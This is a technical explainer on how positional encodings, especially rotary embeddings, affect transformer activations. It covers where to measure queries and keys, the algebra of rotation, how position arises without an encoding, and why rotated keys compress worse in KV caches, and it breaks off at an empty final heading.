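# Measuring Transformer Activations With and Without Positional Encoding

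## Where position enters a transformer and where it can be measured

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, take a sequence of tokens as input, where each token is a word or piece of a word. A positional encoding is any mechanism that gives a transformer the position of each token in the sequence. The transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer before using it to predict the next token. The numbers computed inside the network as it runs are its activations. Interpretability researchers read these activations, and sometimes overwrite them, to work out how a trained network computes its outputs.

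Most activations in a language model depend on both content (which tokens the text contains) and position (where they stand). A model needs both because sentences with the same words can differ in meaning, as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" do. A researcher may still want to separate their effects, for example to learn whether some part of the network picks out an earlier token because of what the token is or because it stands three places back. The obvious experiment is to measure the model with and without its positional encoding. What this comparison can show depends on where the encoding acts.

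### One token through one attention layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. A transformer language model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between tokens. The feed-forward layers that alternate with them apply the same function to each token separately, so they don't use word order directly.

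An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Here is what one head does for the token at position m, whose residual stream vector is xₘ.

1. The head multiplies xₘ by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The products are the token's query qₘ, key kₘ and value vₘ. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.
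2. It takes the dot product of qₘ with the key kₙ of each token n and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. The result is the attention score of that pair. In a language model a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever n comes after m, so that no token draws on later ones.
3. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. This turns the row of scores into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.
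4. The head averages the value vectors of all the tokens, using these weights.
5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, which restores the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to xₘ.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, a large d would therefore give large scores, where softmax has almost no gradient.

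Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, while its values and output matrix determine what information it copies from them. This matters here because the most common positional encoding acts only on the queries and keys.

### Why attention needs a position signal

Apart from the mask, nothing in the five steps refers to the numbers m and n. A score depends on two vectors and would be the same if the tokens stood next to each other or a thousand places apart. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, puts this in one line. Let X be the matrix with one row per token and P any reordering of the rows. Then, without a mask,

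Attn(PX) = P Attn(X).

Reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. The layer would give the word "dog" the same output vector in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog."

The causal mask weakens this result. The first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens, so positions are no longer interchangeable. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, conjecture that a model can approximate a token's absolute position from the number of tokens it can attend to. A model or layer trained without explicit positional encoding is called NoPE, and its attention score is the plain dot product of step 2. Switching off the encoding in a model trained with one gives the same formula, but the weights differ because only the NoPE model could adapt to the missing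 encoding during training.

### Adding a vector or turning one

Vaswani and colleagues supplied position by addition. They gave each position its own vector, built from sines and cosines of different frequencies, and added it to the token's embedding at the bottom of the stack. Other models, GPT-3 among them, learn the position vectors in training. Both are forms of absolute position embedding, or APE. If eₘ is the embedding of the token and pₘ the vector for its position, the first layer receives

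xₘ = eₘ + pₘ.

Everything the layer computes from xₘ, including the value vector, then depends partly on pₘ. The attention score is a dot product of two sums, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) expand into four terms in *Deconstructing Positional Information*: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Because the residual stream is a running sum, pₘ remains available to later layers unless some layer cancels it.

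Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the input. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed to rotate the queries and keys inside each attention layer, between steps 1 and 2 above. For a query with only two entries, q₁ and q₂, at position m, the rotated query is

q₁′ = q₁ cos(mθ) − q₂ sin(mθ)

q₂′ = q₁ sin(mθ) + q₂ cos(mθ)

This is a rotation in a plane by the angle mθ, where m is the token's position and θ is a fixed constant. It leaves the vector at position 0 unchanged, turns the vector at position 1 by θ, the one at position 2 by 2θ, and so on. Keys are rotated the same way, each according to its own position. The rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length.

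A real head has d entries, so RoPE splits them into d/2 pairs, or rotation planes, and turns each at its own speed. Plane i turns by mθᵢ, with

θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d), for i = 1, 2, …, d/2.

Write Rₘ for the matrix that carries out all these rotations for position m. It has the small two-by-two rotations along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The whole head then computes

qₘ′ = Rₘ W_Q xₘ and kₙ′ = Rₙ W_K xₙ, with the score qₘ′ · kₙ′ / √d.

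In the dot product the two rotations partly cancel, and what remains of them depends only on the distance between the tokens.

With d = 128, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token and completes a revolution in a little over six tokens, while the slowest turns by about 0.000115 radians per token and would need some 54,000 tokens. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, note that some models, such as Llama 3, use a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000, which slows every plane except the fastest. They describe RoPE as one of the most widely used encodings in large language models.

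RoPE implementations differ in ways that can spoil a measurement. Some pair neighbouring entries of the vector, and others pair the first half with the second half, so measuring a single plane requires knowing which convention the model follows. Some models also rotate only part of each vector. In the three models that Jonasson (2025) examined in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, RoPE rotates 32 of 64 entries per head in Phi-1, 64 of 192 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and all 128 in Llama-2-7B. The unrotated entries contribute to the attention score through an ordinary dot product.

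RoPE does not rotate values. Li's explanation is that position mainly affects which tokens a head should attend to, while what the head gathers from them is still content. Elhage and colleagues likewise observe that rotary attention puts no positional information into the residual stream, though this is true only of the direct route. The attention weights depend on position, so the head's output, which is an average using those weights, can depend on it too. Step 5 adds this output to the residual stream. From the second layer on, both the stream and the queries computed from it can therefore carry traces of position, even before the queries are rotated.

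APE enters the model at a single place, so position can be removed there, but RoPE has to be removed in every layer that uses it.

### The measuring points

Studies of transformer activations often read only the residual stream at the end of each layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) measures activations at eight points in each block, including the outputs of the attention module, the normalization steps and the feed-forward module. These points still don't isolate the rotation that RoPE applies, because it happens inside the attention module and the paper measures only that module's final output.

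TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability work, places named "hooks" in the module's code where a researcher can read or replace a vector. The table follows the order of the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026).

| Measuring point | What it holds | Hook | How RoPE affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The token's running vector as the layer receives it | (outside the attention module) | Only through earlier layers |
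| Pre-rotation vectors | Query and key just before RoPE | `hook_q`, `hook_k` | Only through earlier layers |
| Post-rotation vectors | Query and key just after RoPE | `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` | Directly, by the token's own position |
| Attention scores | Scaled dot products, with the mask already in place | `hook_attn_scores` | Directly, by the distance between the two tokens |
| Attention weights | Scores after softmax | `hook_pattern` | Through every score in the row |
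| Layer output | What the attention layer adds to the stream | `hook_result` (one vector per head) | Through the weights |

Models of the OLMo family normalize their queries and keys after the projection and before the rotation. In this code, `hook_q` and `hook_k` come before that normalization, so the vectors they record are not quite the ones that RoPE rotates. Keys read from a cache, where a model keeps the keys of earlier tokens while it generates text, may be rotated or unrotated. Li notes that software usually stores these keys in rotated form, whereas TransformerLens stores them unrotated and applies the rotation again at each step.

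The probe is one of three basic tools that researchers use at these points. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from recorded activations while the model stays frozen. Haviv and colleagues, for example, trained a small network to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1023, from its vector after each layer. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The choice of measuring point also affects the result. In more than 144,000 evaluations, Odonnat and colleagues gained more accuracy by choosing the layer and module together than by choosing only the best residual-stream layer.

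Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the output changes. Gu and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists alternatives to zero, such as the component's average activation or one sampled from another input, and warns that the outcome depends on this choice, which researchers often leave unstated.

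Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) finds that patching one site at a time leaves some of the possible hypotheses undetected, and that in the class it analyses, this undetected part grows with the number of sites. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore seems too generous in crediting the method with "definitive causal claims".

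### What else changes when the rotation is off

A researcher might switch off a head's rotation to see what the head would do on content alone. In a toy case, the head has a single plane that turns by 1 radian per token. Three successive tokens all have the key (2, 0) but different values, and the last token has the query (2, 0). With the rotation on, the last token's scores are 2.83 for itself, 1.53 for the token before it and −1.18 for the first. Softmax turns these into weights of 77.5%, 21.1% and 1.4%. With the rotation off, all three scores are 2.83 and each token gets a third of the weight.

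For this one head and these vectors, the second set of weights is a reasonable measure of attention without the rotation. But the head now adds an even blend of three values to the residual stream, where it used to add mostly the last one. Every later layer computes its queries, keys and values from this altered stream. If the researcher then finds different attention weights at layer 20, the cause may be the missing rotation in that layer, the altered input from the nineteen layers below, or both. The altered input may also be of a kind that the later layers never received in training.

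Researchers have responded in four ways. The most cautious is to leave the model unchanged, save the vectors before and after the rotation, and calculate any alternative score offline without feeding it back into the model. Jonasson's analysis of queries and keys mostly uses vectors recorded before the rotation.

An experiment can also keep the rotation but change the position it uses. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts a protein's first amino acid, gave a token the rotation for a different place in the sequence. It also switched RoPE off for one token, in one layer at a time, and let the rest of the network run on the result.

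The remaining option is to train a language model from scratch with no positional encoding, as Haviv and colleagues did. Every layer of such a model receives the kind of input it had in training, but the weights are different, so findings about it may not hold for a model trained with RoPE.

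## What the algebra of rotation settles

The rotation formula is enough to answer some questions about measuring a model with and without RoPE, without an experiment. These answers hold for any weights and any text, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

### Length and reversal

Take a single rotation plane, with query entries q₁ and q₂. After the rotation, the squared length is

(q₁ cos mθ − q₂ sin mθ)² + (q₁ sin mθ + q₂ cos mθ)² = q₁² + q₂².

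In the squared length of each rotated pair of coordinates, the cross terms cancel, and sin² + cos² = 1 reduces the remaining terms to the original squared length. The rotation therefore preserves the length of the vector's component in each plane, and so the length of the whole vector. A researcher who measures only the lengths of queries and keys will get the same numbers before and after the rotation.

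The rotation also has an inverse. Turning by −mθ undoes a turn by mθ, or in matrix terms, RₘᵀRₘ is the identity. Anyone who has a post-rotation vector and its position can recover the pre-rotation vector exactly, so RoPE destroys no information about the token. If a probe reads a property well before the rotation and badly after it, the vector still encodes that property, but in a form the probe can't read.

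The original vector cannot be recovered without knowing the position. In a plane that turns a quarter-circle per token, the vector (0, 1) could have started as (0, 1) at position 0 or as (1, 0) at position 1. In *Rethinking RoPE*, Liu and Zhou (2025) use "reversibility" to mean something else, that different positions must have different rotation matrices, so that the matrix identifies the position. They note that a single plane meets this requirement only within one full turn, or 2π/θ tokens. They add that positions stay well inside that range in practice, which is true of the slowest planes but not of the fastest. In any case, the attention head never has the matrix by itself, only a rotated vector whose angle already combines the effects of position and content.

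### Only the offset enters the score

The dot product of a query rotated for position m and a key rotated for position n is

(Rₘqₘ)ᵀ(Rₙkₙ) = qₘᵀRₘᵀRₙkₙ = qₘᵀRₙ₋ₘkₙ.

The last step holds because turning by −mθ and then by nθ is the same as turning by (n − m)θ, so only the difference between the two positions remains. The offset r = m − n is the number of places by which the key precedes the query. It is 0 when the key is at the query's own token and 1 when it is at the token before.

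Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrite this score in a form that makes it easier to see what each plane does. In each plane, let μ_q and φ_q be the length and angle of the query before rotation, and μ_k and φ_k those of the key. Before the division by √d, the score is

Σ μ_q μ_k cos(rθ + φ_q − φ_k),

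summed over the planes. The lengths set how much a plane can contribute at most, and the cosine sets how much of that it contributes at offset r.

Adding a constant s to every position changes the offset to (m + s) − (n + s), which is still m − n, so no score changes. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves the property in this form and warns that an arbitrary linear map applied after RoPE generally breaks it. If a matrix W multiplies both rotated vectors, the score becomes qₘᵀRₘᵀWᵀWRₙkₙ, and the WᵀW between the two rotations usually keeps them from combining. Compressing or projecting post-rotation vectors before comparing them will therefore usually make the result depend on absolute position.

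In a model whose only positional encoding is RoPE, the invariance extends to the whole network. The first layer receives token embeddings, which contain no positional information. Its attention scores, attention weights, and output stay the same under the shift. The second layer therefore receives the same input as before, and the same argument applies to each later layer, so the final prediction is also unchanged.

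Under APE, by contrast, a shift of s positions replaces each position vector pₘ with pₘ₊ₛ, which affects every term of the score except the one that pairs content with content. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score then changes "almost surely", meaning for all weights and position vectors except a set of probability zero. Subtracting the old score from the new one cancels the content term and leaves a quadratic polynomial in the position vectors. The zeros of such a polynomial fill no volume unless it is zero everywhere, so randomly drawn vectors will miss them. The proof does not establish how large the change is. Under RoPE the change is exactly zero, and the paper's tests on pretrained models agree up to rounding error.

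Renumbering tokens is different from inserting new tokens before them. Zhang and colleagues have the second case in mind, where a passage moves k places because k other tokens now precede it. In a RoPE model, the offsets within the passage stay the same, and so do the first-layer attention scores between its tokens. But those tokens can now also attend to the inserted ones, so the passage's first-layer output and everything in later layers may change.

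### The unrotated score is the score at offset zero

At offset 0 the rotation matrix is the identity, so the RoPE score is the plain dot product of the pre-rotation query and key, which is how the unrotated score is defined. The unrotated score for any query and key is therefore the score the RoPE head would compute if the key were at the query's position.

Removing the rotation therefore sets the offset to zero for every key in the row, rather than taking position out of the head's formula. Giving every token the same position number has the same effect, whichever number is used.

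In training, offset 0 occurs only when a token attends to itself, so the key at that offset always comes from the same token as the query. With the rotation off, keys from other tokens are at offset 0 too. The thousandth token of a text, for example, has one key at each offset from 0 to 999 in training, but a thousand keys at offset 0 with the rotation off. No text processed with ordinary position numbers can produce such a row.

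Removing the rotation scores every token as if it were at distance zero, but this doesn't always raise the scores of distant tokens. It would if scores always decayed with distance, and Su and colleagues list such decay among RoPE's useful properties. Barbero and colleagues show that the decay appears when query and key are the same constant vector, so that they start out aligned and rotation can only reduce their alignment. If the two are independent random vectors with normally distributed entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. And for any query and any distance r, there is a key that scores highest at exactly that distance. Setting φ_k = φ_q + rθ in every plane gives such a key, because all the cosines in the polar form then equal 1 at offset r.

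*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) applies a similar symmetry to a model before training. The model's random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating one of them doesn't change the distribution of their dot product. An untrained causal head spreads its attention about evenly over the available tokens, whether RoPE is on or off. If switching off the rotation systematically affects a trained model, the effect comes from how training fitted the weights to the rotation.

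### An example with two planes

Suppose a head's vectors have four entries, giving two planes that rotate by 1 and 0.01 radians per token. If the query and key are both (1, 0, 1, 0), each has length 1 and angle 0 in both planes, so the score before division by √d is cos(r) + cos(0.01r).

| Offset | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (also the unrotated score) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
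| 1 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 1.540 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 1.958 |
| 100 | 0.862 | 0.540 | 1.403 |
| 314 | 0.987 | −1.000 | −0.013 |

For a key three places back, removing the rotation raises the score from about 0.01 to 2. Nearly all of this change comes from the fast plane, whose contribution goes from −0.990 to 1, while the slow plane's changes by less than 0.001. At offset 314 the score is also close to zero, but this time because the slow plane has made half a turn, while the fast plane has almost returned to its starting point. The total score can't distinguish these two cases, so each plane's contribution has to be measured separately.

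The next example keeps the same query but changes the key to (−0.990, 0.141, 1.000, 0.030), whose angles are 3 and 0.03 radians. This is the construction from the polar form, with r = 3. The score at offset 3 is now 2, and the unrotated score is about 0.01. Removing the rotation therefore eliminates a match the head had, whereas in the first case it created a false one.

The second key also shows why the unrotated score doesn't measure content alone. Its preference for offset 3 is in the angles of the pre-rotation vectors, so it remains when the rotation is removed. Barbero and colleagues found a very similar effect in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, where some heads attend to the previous token whatever that token is. In the idealized version, all keys are identical and the query is a copy of the key turned back by one step, so the two line up at offset 1 and nowhere else nearby.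 Without the rotation, every key scores cos(1), or 54% of the maximum, in the fastest plane, and the head spreads its attention evenly. The 54% comes from the one-place displacement built into the query, so it doesn't measure how well the tokens match.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that this mixing of "what" and "where" makes some tasks hard to learn. They trained transformers to find a given character in a string and return the one a given number of places to its left or right. The models averaged 11% accuracy with RoPE and 95% with PoPE, a variant in which a token's content sets the lengths but not the angles. PoPE also has twice as many frequencies, so the angles may not explain the whole gap. The experiment measures what RoPE models fail to learn on one artificial task, not how much positional information the angles of a given pretrained head contain.

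### How position reaches the pre-rotation vectors

The displacement in a previous-token head is the same at every token position. Pre-rotation vectors can also depend on the token's absolute position. Gu and colleagues treat every token vector, including those in RoPE models, as the sum of a content part and a position part. Under this decomposition, an attention score has the same four terms as under APE, and RoPE multiplies all four by a common factor that depends on the offset. Without this factor, the terms that involve position remain.

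In a RoPE model, the position parts come from earlier attention layers, where the attention weights depend on position. The rotation and the causal mask both cause this dependence, and the mask does so even when the rotation is off in every layer.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, derive the mask's contribution from the softmax. Suppose the scores depend only on the offset, and write f(r) for the score at offset r. The t-th token of a text can attend to t tokens, counting itself. Its attention weight on the token r places back is

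exp(f(r)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(t − 1)).

The numerator of the attention weight depends only on the offset between the two tokens. The denominator gains a positive term with each additional token, so the weight depends on absolute position even though the scores don't. If all scores are equal, the second token gives the one before it a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth token gives the one before it a weight of 1/100.

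This is consistent with the shift theorem. Adding 1,000 to every position number still leaves the hundredth token with 99 tokens before it, and the mask depends only on that count.

Ruscio and colleagues point out that if the infinite sum of these terms converges, Zₜ levels off and the position signal fades in long texts. With RoPE and vectors of bounded length, the sum can't converge. Rotation preserves length, so a score can never fall below minus the product of the two vectors' lengths, divided by √d, and each new token adds at least a fixed positive amount to the denominator. The signal still weakens, because each new term is a smaller fraction of the total, which makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

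Because of the mask, the first token can also attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its vector at every layer depends only on which token it is. Many models start every text with the same marker token. Later tokens then have one key and one value that don't vary with the text, which makes a convenient reference point. Ruscio and colleagues traced absolute position in the attention of three pretrained RoPE models to the softmax denominator and to position-dependent content in the residual stream. Part of that content comes from the first token.

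The mask can also produce a preference for nearby tokens. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen without learned parameters or dependencies between the input tokens. A small calculation shows one way it can happen. Suppose each token's value is an independent random vector with mean zero, and a first layer with uniform attention replaces each token's vector with the average of all the values so far. The average at position m then shares its first n terms with the average at an earlier position n, and the expected cosine between the two is about √(n/m). For the hundredth token, that is 0.995 with the token just before it, 0.5 with the 25th token and 0.1 with the first. A second layer that normalizes these vectors and takes plain dot products will score recent tokens higher, without any positional encoding. A real layer also adds its input back, which weakens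 the effect.

Averaging also affects the size of the output. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a causal transformer with random weights and no positional encoding. The transformer's attention is nearly uniform, so the attention output at position m is roughly an average of m independent vectors, and its variance is proportional to 1/m. With a residual stream of 768 numbers and weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02, the paper's formula gives a variance of 0.094 at the first token and 0.00018 at the 512th. When the researchers fed the untrained, frozen model random vectors instead of text, a probe could still estimate each token's position from the model's output, and its accuracy improved with the number of layers.

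Without the causal mask, every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same everywhere and no longer indicates position. Attention in an untrained RoPE model is also close to uniform, so with a causal mask, the variance should fall with position there too.

### A layer that can count

Random weights give only a statistical trace of position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that suitable weights let the first layer of a NoPE model recover the position exactly. They construct these weights by hand for texts that begin with a marker token.

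1. Reserve three entries of the embedding. The first is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the marker and 0 for all other tokens. The third is 0 and will receive the result.
2. Let the key matrix read only the first entry. All keys are then identical, so whatever the query is, the t-th token has t equal scores and gives each token a weight of 1/t.
3. Let the value matrix read only the second entry. The marker then has the value 1 and every other token has 0, so the weighted average is 1/t.
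4. Let the output matrix write this number into the third entry. The feed-forward layer, which can approximate any reasonable function if it is wide enough, converts 1/t into t.

Later layers can turn these absolute positions into relative ones. Suppose two entries of the query at position t are 1 and −t, and the matching entries of the key at position i are i and 1. Together they add i − t, the negative of the distance, to the dot product. The score is then a content term minus the distance, which penalizes tokens further back.

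The counting layer also works with RoPE. The query in step 2 is arbitrary, so it can be zero. A zero vector stays zero when rotated, so all scores are zero and the weights are again 1/t. A RoPE model can therefore hold an exact position count in its residual stream, and the pre-rotation queries and keys of every later layer can contain it too.

This proves that such weights exist, but experiments on trained NoPE models have to show whether training finds them. The proof relies on a feed-forward layer that can approximate any function, which Barbero and colleagues consider a practical limitation. Numerical precision is a further obstacle. At t = 1000, the values 1/t and 1/(t + 1) differ by a tenth of a percent, less than the gap between neighbouring numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

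### When all tokens are identical

The counting layer works only if the marker differs from the other tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when all tokens are the same. If a NoPE model receives one token repeated, with no marker in front, all queries are equal and so are all keys, so the t-th token again gives each token up to and including itself a weight of 1/t. The values are also equal, and the average of any number of equal vectors is that same vector, so every position gets the same output. Normalization and feed-forward layers process each token separately, so they preserve this equality, and the next layer also starts from identical vectors. The model therefore makes the same prediction at every position.

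Barbero and colleagues use repeated tokens in a similar way to prove that a single NoPE head can't learn to always attend to the previous token. Their result is compatible with the proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which later layers use a count that an earlier layer made using the marker.

With RoPE, the attention weights on a constant sequence are generally no longer uniform, as Gelberg and colleagues also prove. The outputs are still identical at every position, because RoPE doesn't rotate the values, and a weighted average of equal vectors is the same for any weights that add up to 1. On this input, the queries and keys before rotation therefore contain no positional information in any layer. If a layer's attention weights favor some of the available tokens over others, only the rotation in that layer can be the cause. This makes a constant sequence a useful check on measurement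 code, provided the software doesn't add a marker token at the start.

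## Recording queries and keys on both sides of the rotation

Recording queries and keys before and after the rotation, and making every comparison on the saved copies, does not change the model's predictions or the input to any layer.

Much of this kind of data comes from engineers trying to save memory. As a model generates text, it stores keys and values in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights when the text is long. Anyone compressing the keys has to choose whether to do it before or after the rotation, and several groups measured both.

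### Placing the two recordings

In many RoPE models, the pre-rotation key is the output of the key projection, W_K xₙ. In *KV-COBRA*, a study of cache compression, Ha, Lee and Jeon (2026) recorded it with a hook on every key projection in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each calibration run used one forward pass over 32 texts of 1,024 tokens. Working with keys after the rotation took more effort because the rotation happens inside the attention function, which they had to replace with a modified version.

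To catch most mistakes, the researcher can rotate the saved pre-rotation vector by the angles for its position and compare the result with the saved post-rotation vector. The two should agree up to rounding. If the lengths agree but the entries don't, the likely causes are the wrong pairing of coordinates, the wrong position numbers or the wrong base. If the lengths differ, the code between the two recording points does more than rotate the vector.

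Query-key normalization, mentioned earlier for the OLMo models, is a common example. Qwen3 models divide each query and key by its root mean square, multiply each entry by a learned gain, and then rotate. Recording before the division would do little harm by itself, since the division changes only a vector's length. Missing the gains matters more because they can stretch the two coordinates of a rotation plane by different amounts, which changes the angle in that plane. The first recording in these models should therefore come after the normalization.

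**Shared key heads.** Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads, so four query heads use each key. Each key therefore has four scores for the same query token, and "the attention this key receives" has no single value. *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues, 2026) tries two ways of selecting the most important keys despite this: averaging the weights within each group of query heads, and keeping a key if any head in the group selects it. Some software copies each key four times before computing scores, so a recording made after that step appears to contain 32 key heads, although only 8 are distinct.

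FlashAttention and similar fused GPU routines compute scores, softmax and the weighted average in one pass and never store the full table of scores. The researcher can switch to slower code that stores it, or save the queries and keys and compute the scores later. For 4,096 tokens in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the queries and keys take 42 megabytes at 16 bits per value, while the scores of all heads take about 1.07 gigabytes. Some fused routines also apply the rotation. The one in *SALS* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens, reconstructs their compressed keys and rotates them in a single pass.

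A cache that holds only rotated keys is still usable because the rotation can be reversed. But the cache contains no queries, since the model needs each query only once. If the software has dropped tokens to save memory, a key's index in the cache no longer matches its position in the text, so reversing the rotation using that index gives the wrong vector.

### Recomputing scores offline

From saved pre-rotation vectors, a researcher can calculate the score of any query and key at any offset r:

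s(r) = qᵀ R₋ᵣ k / √d.

With the true offset, this should match the score the model computed, so comparing the two provides a second check on the recording. With r = 0, it is the unrotated score. The researcher can do this for every key in a row, apply the same mask and softmax as the model, and compare the resulting weights with the model's actual attention weights.

Offline recomputation doesn't affect later layers, because the results stay in the researcher's script. Layer 21 still receives the output that layer 20 produced with its rotation on. Any difference between the two sets of attention weights at layer 20 therefore comes entirely from that layer's rotation, an effect that a propagated ablation doesn't isolate. However, offline recomputation doesn't show what the model would have predicted using the weights computed without rotation. The layer's input also still includes the effects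 of rotations in earlier layers.

Mu and colleagues used such a comparison to test whether unrotated scores can find the tokens a model attends to. They took the queries and keys of all heads before RoPE was applied, projected them into one smaller shared space, and selected the tokens with the highest dot products there. Then they added up the attention that the full model gave to those tokens. In three Llama and Mistral models, the selected tokens mostly held over 90% of the attention in layers 2 to 29, but less than 50% in layers 0 and 1.

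That result is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a head gives the first token of a text 90% of its attention and the next four tokens 6%, 2%, 1% and 1%, while the unrotated scores rank the fourth token highest and the first token second. Those two tokens hold 91% of the real attention, although the unrotated scores put the wrong one first and leave out the second token, which gets most of the remaining attention. Trained models often give the opening tokens a disproportionate share, so the overlap can be high even when the attention weights are quite different.

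The results for the complete SALS system don't settle the matter either. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 32.65 unmodified and 32.26 with SALS at its milder setting. But in that test SALS used unrotated scores only to help choose tokens. It always kept the first 16 tokens and the latest 64, whatever their scores, left layers 0, 1 and 31 out of the selection, and rotated the selected keys before computing the final weights. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model can work without rotation.

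### Rotated keys are harder to compress

One head's recorded keys form a cloud of points, in a 128-dimensional space for most of the models here. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most, then the next, and so on. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, the cloud has low effective rank, and a few numbers are enough to reconstruct each key closely.

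Mu and colleagues found that it took more components to hold 90% of the variance in the keys after the rotation than before it, in both Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, Krishnan and Schulz (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They arranged the keys of four neighbouring layers in a block with separate axes for heads, tokens, vector entries and layers. They compressed the block with a Tucker decomposition, which keeps a limited number of directions along each axis. The table gives the reconstruction error relative to the size of the keys, for texts of 1,024 tokens.

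| Compression | Mistral-7B, before rotation | Mistral-7B, after | LLaMA-2-13B, before rotation | LLaMA-2-13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.131 | 0.212 | 0.141 | 0.231 |
| 3× | 0.176 | 0.269 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| 4× | 0.198 | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 6× | 0.226 | 0.334 | 0.240 | 0.344 |
| 8× | 0.243 | 0.363 | 0.255 | 0.360 |

The error is 41% to 64% higher after the rotation. The abstract describes this increase as a loss of 41% to 64% of the keys' "compressibility", which isn't quite accurate. The gap looks even larger in terms of storage, because in both models rotated keys compressed twofold are less accurate than unrotated keys compressed fourfold.

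The decomposition has to divide its storage budget among the axes, and a worse division after the rotation could have caused the gap. Krishnan and Schulz tested this by applying the division chosen for the unrotated keys to the rotated ones, and the gap grew. They also found that in Mistral, the rotation reduced the share of energy in the eight strongest directions more along the token axis (from 82.5% to 65.3%) than along the axis of vector entries (from 38.9% to 33.2%).

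Ha and colleagues ran every compression method in their study on keys from before and after the rotation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compressing before the rotation gave lower perplexity each time.

### Why the rotation spreads the keys out

A rotation can't change the shape of a cloud, so it may seem odd that it changes the number of components. The reason is that each position has its own rotation, and the analysis pools the keys of all positions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the keys before the rotation. Ha and colleagues point out that a fixed set of directions then has to fit the average

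E_p[R(p) Σ R(p)ᵀ],

where R(p) is the rotation for position p and E_p is the average over positions.

Suppose the keys in one plane have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first axis holds 90% of the variance. If the plane makes many full turns over the text, the direction of greatest variance points every way equally often. The pooled variance is then 5 along both axes, and no direction holds more than half. Correlations between planes also disappear. Two planes whose entries rise and fall together before the rotation can share one component, but the correlation averages out when the planes turn at different speeds.

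Ha and colleagues note that fast-rotating planes flatten first, while slow-rotating ones may hardly change. For queries and keys with 128 entries and a rotary base of 10,000, the slowest plane turns by only about 7 degrees over 1,024 tokens.

RoPE rotates the average key too, and this can matter more than the spread around it. If every key has nearly the same component, (5, 0), in a fast plane, there is almost no variance in that plane before the rotation. After it, the keys lie on a circle of radius 5, with a mean close to zero and a variance of about 12.5 along each axis, although no vector has changed length. Mu and colleagues write that RoPE increases the variance of the keys, which is consistent with rotation preserving length if part of what was constant across tokens has become variation.

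The extra components therefore contain no new information about the tokens. At any single position, the rotated keys have the same number of strong directions as the unrotated ones. A compression method could undo the effect by using a separate set of directions for each position, which Ha and colleagues mention but leave for later work.

### Where the difference nearly disappears

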